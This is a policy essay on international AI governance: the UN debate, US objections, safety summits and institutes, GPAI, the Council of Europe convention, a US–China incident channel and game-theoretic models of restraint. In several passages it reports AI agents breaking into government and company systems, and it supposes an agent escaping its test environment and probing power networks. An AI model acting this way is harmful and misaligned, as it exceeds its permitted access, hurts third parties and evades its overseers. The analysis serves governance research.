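Amodei's suggestion would give an agency a manageable start, because states already agree that biological weapons are unacceptable and most have banned them by treaty. The agency would also test whether verification works on a narrow question before anyone applies it to AI development as a whole.

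Delangue was wary of concentrating control, and said the biggest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Hugging Face had defended itself using a Chinese model because comparable American tools restricted such use more heavily, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). A safety standard that stops a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping victims defend themselves.

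The governments disagreed more than the briefers did. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN and establish a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

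China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the Chinese position as support for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. That is more open than the American position, but China has not had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and it risks little by supporting oversight in principle as long as the United States refuses.

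Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council on behalf of the United States that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy representative also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and said that any dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments. The Council's five permanent members therefore either supported very different kinds of oversight or opposed it. Any of the five could veto a binding decision.

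Guterres went further when the Council returned to technology and conflict on 24 November. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because societies hold the makers to account. His proposal is close to the Call's third request, but the Secretary-General can only propose the framework, and governments would have to create it.

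### The American case against global governance

The US government objects in principle to international control, so a better design for an agency would not remove the objection. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that adopting AI would not make the future better if "bureaucracies and centralised control" governed it, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On this view, AI's benefits come from wide adoption, which an international authority would slow in every country at once.

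American officials also object on grounds of sovereignty. At the Security Council in September 2025, they argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control over their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan says that international efforts tend to promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over these efforts.

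The United States offers an alternative in which other countries can buy American chips, models and software and run them under their own laws. Officials call this arrangement "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. American practice would then become the global standard through use, without a treaty.

President Trump called international AI oversight a "globalist scheme" the day before the Council met (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Officials below him have been more open to cooperation. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing responses to certain security threats with allies (Nextgov, 2026, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating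 on 'real-world harms'*).

Parts of this case have merit. International organisations do revise rules slowly, and a bad global rule is harder to correct than a national one. The concern about China is also practical, since an inspectorate with staff from many countries could be used to steal American training methods. Supporters need to show that an agency could protect such secrets, and the technology for doing so is unfinished.

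The sovereignty argument is weaker, because it can also support an international agency. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI built in the United States got into an Australian government system, and Australia's control over its own AI policy did not prevent this. Oweke argues in *Who is accountable when AI goes global* that a patchwork of national rules can create and worsen such cross-border harms, and that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce them. Altman similarly told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

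One can accept much of the American complaint about central bureaucracy and still want common standards. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a single global AI agency because AI raises different problems in different fields, and would update the UN's existing institutions instead. This is a good argument against making one body responsible for everything from medical software to copyright. It is less persuasive against a small body dealing only with a handful of frontier developers, because no existing UN institution has the expertise or access to do that. The certification model would also leave national governments to write and enforce the rules.

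*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the views of other leaders, even China's Xi Jinping. Isolation may embarrass the United States, but it does not weaken its bargaining position much, because so much of the world's AI computing power is there. The other countries could begin by agreeing on test methods, training evaluators and defining incidents without American permission. They would need that permission to inspect the main American developers, so an agency founded without the United States would at first verify mostly what those companies chose to show it.

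## Coordination without a new organisation: summits, safety institutes, the OECD and the US–China incident deal

Governments have coordinated a fair amount on AI without founding an organisation. Since 2023 they have held summits, tested models together and written a treaty. They have also merged a small partnership into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Some of this happened faster than anyone could have set up a new body, but several arrangements changed direction when governments did.

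### The summits from Bletchley to Paris

Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it that November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release for dangers to national security and the public.

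At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

| Promise | Summit | What happened |
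|---|---|---|
| A shared scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley | Kept, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Government testing of new models before release | Bletchley | Partly kept; access remained voluntary |
| Published company safety frameworks | Seoul | Partly kept; 12 of the 20 companies had one by March 2025 |
| Government proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | Not kept; the Paris summit adopted no thresholds |

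The promised testing started slowly. In late 2024 the British and American safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the agreement did not say which models it covered or how long testers would get, so a company could cooperate on one model and not on the next. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety information, which the company published weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no body was responsible for deciding whether it was.

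The promise to publish safety frameworks worked better, mainly because it had a deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in about the ten days before the Paris summit of February 2025. A month later, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 published frameworks, none of them from the three Chinese signatories.

Governments made less progress on their own commitments. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on identifying when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. No capability thresholds had been agreed by September 2026, when the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked for an institution that would act on them.

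France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit", and by then the agenda had moved mostly to investment, jobs, energy use and access. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. A new foundation, Current AI, started with $400 million in commitments for public-interest AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

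About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

The change of president in Washington explains only part of the shift. Seoul had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and a summit with 60 signatories will naturally discuss access, which is what most of them want. India took this further in New Delhi in 2026. Each host chooses the topics, and there is no permanent staff to remind the next host of unfinished business, so a deadline set at one summit is useful only if the next host cares about it.

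### The network of AI safety institutes

Unlike the summits, which bring ministers together for two days, the safety institutes employ people who test models all year. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The international network that followed has ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

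The network's most concrete work is joint testing. If Japan and Canada each test the same model and get different results, a government cannot tell whether the model is safer in one country or whether the two teams ran the test differently. The network's members run joint exercises to find out how much of the difference comes from the method.

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in setup, such as how a team worded the prompt or ran the model, affected the scores. A treaty rule that a model must score below 20 per cent on a test of dangerous capabilities would mean little until the parties agreed on such details.

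Singapore led the second exercise, whose results came out in June 2025. All nine members of the network other than the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

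Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, though the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams also compared human grading of the answers with grading by a second AI model. The AI grader was less reliable in some languages than in others, so people still had to check its work. This adds to the cost, because a small institute that could afford to grade 100,000 answers with a model could not afford to pay fluent Telugu speakers to grade that many.

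A third exercise, published in July 2025, looked at agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The teams chose to focus on how to run the tests rather than on ranking the models. Agents are hard to grade because one that fails to commit a fraud may have refused, or may have got stuck on a broken web form. Both cases get the same score, and graders can tell them apart only by reading the record of the agent's steps.

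These are useful results for a network with no treaty or secretariat, which ran three exercises in about a year. But the multilingual exercise and the pilot both used models that were already public, and the network as a whole has no right to examine a developer's unreleased models. None of the exercises was meant to decide whether a company could release a model.

The institutes changed with their governments. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department also gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which fits poorly with joint standard-setting.

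In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The change was a political retreat, but the joint exercises had been about measurement from the start, and a narrower technical description probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The network kept its ten members through a change of US government that ended American support for much else.

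### The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) tested whether a small body devoted to AI could operate independently. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They wanted experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise governments without the slow procedures of an existing organisation. The first Trump administration resisted because it worried that the panel would hold back American AI, but dropped its opposition in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. He later argued against global AI governance for the United States at the New Delhi summit.

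The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, and grew to 29 members. It had no treaty. Its secretariat was at the OECD in Paris, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported working groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation. The groups mostly produced reports and pilot projects. In 2023, one group argued that companies should have to supply a reliable detector with any model that generates text or images. The EU's AI Act later required a related measure, machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but it is hard to know how much the group contributed to that requirement.

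The OECD was doing similar work to the Global Partnership on AI, with more staff. It had published its AI Principles in 2019, a year before the partnership opened, and the EU later based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Most of the partnership's members also belonged to the OECD. Both bodies were in the same city, and a ministry could end up sending the same officials to each to discuss AI.

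At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept the GPAI name. Its 44 member countries, which have equal standing, are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

One reading is that the separate initiative failed. It produced advice that no government had to answer, when many other bodies were doing the same, and it never had a single committed funder like the Solar Alliance's. A kinder reading is that the merger saved the useful parts, giving the experts a larger audience and the six countries outside the OECD a say in its AI work. Both readings suggest judging a new issue-based body by whether it does something its members cannot already get from an organisation they pay for. Running joint procurement or inspecting data centres would pass that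 test, but producing another series of expert reports probably would not.

The OECD has since worked on the recurring problem of what counts as an AI incident. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". For example, an agent opening a hospital's patient records is an incident, while an agent finding an unsecured way into the hospital's network and stopping there is a hazard.

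In February 2025 the OECD followed this with a common reporting format of 29 items, of which only a few are mandatory. The common definition that Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for could therefore build on this work. But neither the OECD's definition nor its format requires anyone to report. China does not belong to the OECD, and Senegal is the only African country among the 44 members, so countries outside the group would still have to accept a definition agreed there.

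### The Council of Europe's convention

Unlike the other cases here, the Council of Europe's convention is legally binding. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and adopted it in May 2024.

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By the end of 2025 it still lacked the required ratifications. The Solar Alliance needed 15 ratifications and had them within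 a year of opening for signature, but its members committed to much less.

Each party must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to complain and get a remedy when a system seriously affects their rights. For example, if a welfare office's software wrongly flagged a claimant as a fraud and stopped their payments, the party would have to make sure that the claimant could learn enough about the decision to challenge it. Parties must also assess risks before and during a system's use, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

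The exemptions matter more for AI safety than the duties do:

- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
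- For private companies acting on their own account, each party can choose between applying the convention's duties directly and addressing the risks by "other appropriate measures".

Under the last of these, one party could require a chatbot company to assess its effects on users' rights and fine it for failing to do so, while another could issue voluntary guidance, and both could say they complied. The United States was among the governments that pressed for this flexibility and might not have signed without it.

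The research exemption would cover much of the work inside a frontier laboratory. An internal model that only writes code for its own developers is probably exempt. The internal OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face is a harder case, because breaking into other people's systems could affect their rights, but this would become clear only after the break-in.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention, using the Council of Europe's staff. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can make recommendations, hold public hearings and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect a company or fine a state. This is a sensible way to supervise general duties about rights, which national courts will mostly have to apply anyway, but it would work poorly for a limit on dangerous models. By the time a report arrived after two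 years, companies would long since have replaced the models it described.

### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Of the arrangements above, only the summits include both the United States and China, which train the most capable models. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round before the administration left office. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

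The subject came up again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but they did not formalise anything, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

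Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China reached a deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese government's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but refers to AI instead of SI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the channel. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

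#### What would trigger a call

The announcements do not define an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. The November wording is wider because it includes serious incidents that may not threaten national security, such as a model leaking a million people's medical records. It is also narrower because it excludes threats that involve neither country's models, such as an attack on a power grid by criminals using a third country's model.

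Bessent also told the news site Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The interview was published a week after the announcement, but in it Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought that Beijing would agree. Unless the interview was out of date, the leaders had agreed to have a channel before their officials had agreed how to use it.

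Bessent said in that interview that a Chinese model called Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. The people best placed to notice the leak were in San Francisco. It is not obvious which government should have called the other, or whether a leak of this kind is serious enough for a call, and the two governments need to settle both questions.

Six weeks after the deal, little of this was clearer. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 11 November that the governments would share testing methods. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* notes that his remarks included no start date for the channel and no procedure for handling alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain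 Unclear* adds that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working.

#### What the deal leaves out

The channel connects governments, but companies usually learn of an incident first. When a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, American officials could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had told them promptly. Lim and Kok call the lack of a role for the private sector a major gap. A domestic rule requiring developers to report serious incidents within, say, 24 hours would fill that gap on the American side without further talks with China.

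The deal also does not cover chips. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), export controls were not part of the September talks. Leaving them out probably helped the two sides reach a deal, but the dispute over them has continued. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The deal does not limit what either country may build, or let either side check whether the other has reported everything.

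Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred once to "any military decisions" and at other times to "major" military actions, so it is unclear whether the understanding covers, for example, a single drone strike. At the same meeting, Trump warned against regulating AI while Xi called for human control of it, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

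#### The comparison with Cold War hotlines

News reports compared the channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was a teletype link rather than a telephone, and operators at both ends sent test messages every hour. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, American and Soviet leaders used it to explain what their navies were doing in the Mediterranean.

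A closer parallel is the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and the side that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless. The agreement thus settled in advance when to call and what to do next, which the AI arrangement so far leaves open. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

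If, for example, an American agent escaped its test environment and started probing Chinese power companies' networks, Chinese engineers would see traffic from the United States that looked like the start of a cyberattack. The United States could prevent retaliation by quickly telling China that the agent had escaped and how to block it. China would need grounds to believe the message, because a government that really was attacking would have reason to send the same one. Technical details that China could check for itself, such as the network addresses the agent was using, would help more than assurances.

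The record of direct lines between Washington and Beijing is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases the two sides could have talked, but the Chinese side chose not to. An AI channel may do somewhat better because the side with the runaway system would often want to call. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities to set up such a channel, without first building strategic trust.

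### Speed and participants against staying power

The best argument for working this way is that the people who need to act can start at once. The September deal took five days from public proposal to announcement, and it involves both leading AI powers. The safety institutes ran their first joint test six months after their governments agreed to cooperate. Designing an organisation for either purpose would have taken negotiators years, and the United States would probably have refused to join.

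Informal arrangements can also deal with one problem at a time. The United States can exchange warnings with China while restricting Chinese access to chips, and Britain can test models with Kenya without first agreeing on what fairness means. A universal treaty would tend to make countries negotiate such disputes together.

The weakness of these arrangements is that each depends heavily on who is in office. The Biden administration's talks with China lapsed after one round. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under Biden and has shown no sign of ratifying it under Trump. The September deal rests on a warm relationship between two leaders and the work of a treasury secretary, and a new president could let it lapse without announcing it.

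A treaty would not entirely solve this, since the United States left the Solar Alliance even though it has one. Arrangements seem to last when the next government finds them useful. The American and British institutes survived under new names because both governments still wanted to know what the models could do, and technical staff could carry on with much the same tests. For the same reason, the United States and China would find it hard to give up an incident channel that had once stopped a false alarm.

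Until then, regular contact would help. The hotline's hourly test messages kept trained people at both ends whether or not their leaders were talking. American and Chinese officials could rehearse a fictional incident every few months, using the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards or one of their own. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. These would give both sides some practice before they have to decide quickly whether to believe each other.

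## Why solar power and AI safety pose different problems of cooperation

The solar power that members of the International Solar Alliance install is still useful if other countries stay out. An AI safety agreement is more fragile, because one careless developer outside it can cause the disaster its members are trying to prevent. Some shared work on AI resembles solar cooperation, though, and offering countries help with that work might persuade them to accept limits they would otherwise refuse.

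### Contributions that add up, and weakest links

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from using it. A stable climate is a global example. Countries benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the others.

The economist Scott Barrett explains, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that countries' efforts can combine in different ways:

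- In a summation good, every contribution adds to the total. A tonne less of greenhouse gas helps equally wherever the cut happens.
- In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the result. The world could not eradicate smallpox until the last infected country had eliminated it.
- In a best-shot good, one successful effort is enough. Researchers in the United States developed polio vaccines that the whole world now uses.

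Solar power is close to a summation good. If Mali installs 10 megawatts and Niger installs 20, together they have 30, and Chad doesn't reduce that total by installing none. Countries are also less tempted to leave the work to others, because a country that builds a solar farm keeps the electricity.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety has elements of all three types. Common standards need many contributors, while a single research breakthrough could help everyone. But unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, so preventing a catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the classic example of an island protected by dykes, where the lowest dyke determines everyone's safety.

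### An invented example with ten developers

Suppose that ten companies train frontier models, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. These numbers are invented to show how the risks combine, and are not estimates. The world gets through the year only if all ten companies avoid a disaster:

*joint chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>10</sub>)*

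If every company is at 2 per cent, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. Now suppose nine of the ten companies join a safety agreement and the tenth stays out.

| Risk at each of the nine members | Risk at the outsider | Joint chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

The agreement is well worth having if the outsider stays at 2 per cent, but most of the improvement disappears if the outsider takes more risks and reaches 10 per cent. Eliminating the members' own remaining risk would then reduce the overall risk by only four percentage points, whereas persuading the outsider to return to 2 per cent would reduce it by nearly eight. Members may therefore have good reason to spend money on a company or country that has contributed nothing.

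The example is less strict than the dykes, since the members' precautions still help when the outsider is reckless. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls such intermediate cases "weaker-link" and includes the control of computer viruses among them. AI safety differs from solar power mainly because an outside developer can add danger, while a country outside the ISA at worst contributes nothing.

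The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the companies' risks are independent. If all ten companies used the same flawed training method, their failures would overlap, and the chance of at least one failure would be lower than in the table. But a single company that refused to stop would matter even more, because if the shared flaw made every system catastrophic, nine companies could stop and the tenth would still cause the disaster.

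### Why restraint needs inspection and solar power does not

With some weakest-link goods, no one is tempted to cheat. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to finish, because it could then stop paying for vaccination. With AI, cheating can become more rewarding when others hold back, since a company that presses on alone may gain a valuable lead.

A table with invented payoffs shows the problem. Two developers, A and B, have agreed to hold back a dangerous line of research. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

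| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by cheating, and B is in the same position. If both cheat, each gets 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

Now add an inspector who catches a cheat with probability *p*, and suppose that being caught costs 5. Cheating on a partner who complies is then worth 4 − 5*p* on average, while compliance is worth 3. The two are equal when the chance of detection reaches 20 per cent, and above that compliance pays better. The general rule is:

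*chance of detection needed = extra gain from cheating ÷ cost of being caught*

An inspector can therefore deter violations while missing most of them, but only if the payoff from cheating is modest. If that payoff were 6, the inspector would have to catch 60 per cent of cheats. If it were more than 8, even certain detection would not deter cheating without a heavier penalty.

The penalty also has to be believable. Barrett argues that a threat works only if carrying it out would hurt the cheat and leave the countries that made the threat better off than if they backed down.

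The speed of detection matters as well as its likelihood. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm can advance in secret until it deploys its new model. The longer deployment takes, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint holds only if this delay is short enough, so an inspectorate that reported a year late might not deter any firm.

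Solar cooperation has none of these difficulties, because a member that fails to install its solar pumps gains no advantage over the others and has little reason to hide the failure. The ISA still needs routine audits of its grants.

When governments are tempted to cheat on an agreement, the choice of rule can make inspection easier. Governments spent decades trying to limit the oil that tankers flushed into the sea with their ballast water, but could neither monitor nor enforce the limits. In the 1970s an international convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Officials could easily check for the tanks, and Barrett reports perfect compliance. An AI agreement would likewise be easier to enforce if it required visible equipment, such as tamper-resistant monitors in large data centres, than if it relied on a promise not to train dangerous models. Engineers would first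 have to build monitors that governments trust.

### Where the solar model fits AI

Several kinds of AI safety work do suit a voluntary alliance, because members can benefit even if other countries stay away.

| Shared resource | What members gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test tools | Each country can use them without leaving less for the others | Developers may train on published test questions, which makes the scores misleading |
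| Training for regulators | Small ministries can share teachers and courses | Experienced teachers are scarce |
| Pooled computing power | Researchers can use machines their own country could not afford | Users have to share a limited supply |
| Common datasets | Developers can cover more languages and conditions | Some data is private or could help attackers |
| Incident reporting formats | Governments can compare reports and spot patterns | A format does not make anyone report |

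For example, Kenya and Tanzania could commission safety tests in Swahili through an opt-in programme like the ISA's. Brazil's absence would not make the tests worse. If Uganda joined later, it could use them at little extra cost and add local phrases the original team had missed.

Reporting formats also become more useful as more countries adopt them. Barrett compares international standards to the choice of language in aviation, where a country wants its pilots to speak English if other pilots do. Such standards need negotiation but little enforcement.

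Competitors can also cooperate on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety information and standards. It identifies AI risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification mechanisms as areas where sharing gives rivals little advantage.

Some safety research is harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues regard test protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separable from work that makes AI more capable. Research on aligning advanced systems or making them more reliable, however, can also produce a better product, or one with more military uses. An alliance could safely begin by sharing the separable tools, but its members might refuse to share the research that matters most for frontier models.

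The kind of help the ISA offers can also strengthen a weak link when a country is willing to act but lacks the means. The smallpox campaign succeeded partly because foreign donors provided about $100 million over roughly ten years. By one estimate, eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary contributions arrived slowly, as they have at the ISA. In AI, training and test tools would help a government that wants to supervise a local developer but has no engineers, though they would do little if the government has decided not to supervise.

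### When restraint is in a developer's own interest

The payoff table assumes that a party benefits from cheating if it isn't caught. Some scholars reject this, because an AI catastrophe would also harm those who caused it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but each would rather race than hold back alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that international cooperation is realistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks.

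*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players. The results depend heavily on the size of *r*, and also on whether a second project adds to the danger.

| Expected damage *r* | Each project adds to the danger | A second project adds no danger |
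|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both go ahead, and both gain | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoners' dilemma | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither goes ahead, even if the other does | Each holds back only if it trusts the other to do so |

Conitzer illustrates the bottom right case with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is already lighting them, the other is no safer sitting in the dark and may as well enjoy candles too. The two can therefore get stuck in a situation that both consider crazy.

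If governments are in this position, an agreement would still need inspectors, but mainly to reassure each side that the other was holding back. Both sides would have reason to let them in, which makes this case more hopeful than the prisoners' dilemma.

Whether the leading countries cooperate depends on how much damage their leaders expect from AI, and it is doubtful that they expect enough yet. The American government does not act as if it expected a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the room for a moratorium on superintelligence currently looks limited, but that there are signs of growing concern. In its model, a country that is behind may keep racing even when the leading country prefers to pause. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same danger.

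Conditions other than fear can also encourage cooperation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that making companies liable for unsafe products reduces what they gain by neglecting safety. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race has a smaller advantage over the loser. A promise to share AI's benefits could therefore help sustain a pause, because a country would lose less by coming second.

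### Access in exchange for restraint

Offering access as a reward is attractive because most countries want AI more than they fear it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three things that leading countries or companies could offer: resources such as computing power and training, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They could make any of these conditional on the recipient accepting safety standards.

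Suppose, in the invented payoffs, that every member receives access worth 5 and loses it if caught cheating. Being caught then lowers a cheat's payoff by 10 instead of 5, so the inspector needs to catch only 10 per cent of cheats instead of 20. Access makes imperfect inspection more effective but doesn't replace it, since an undetected cheat keeps both its lead and its access.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests how access to shared computing power might be made conditional, with checks on how much computing went into training a model, whether the model had passed safety evaluations, and where and how it could be used. Ho and colleagues propose instead that a joint safety project reward member states by licensing its commercially valuable inventions to them cheaply.

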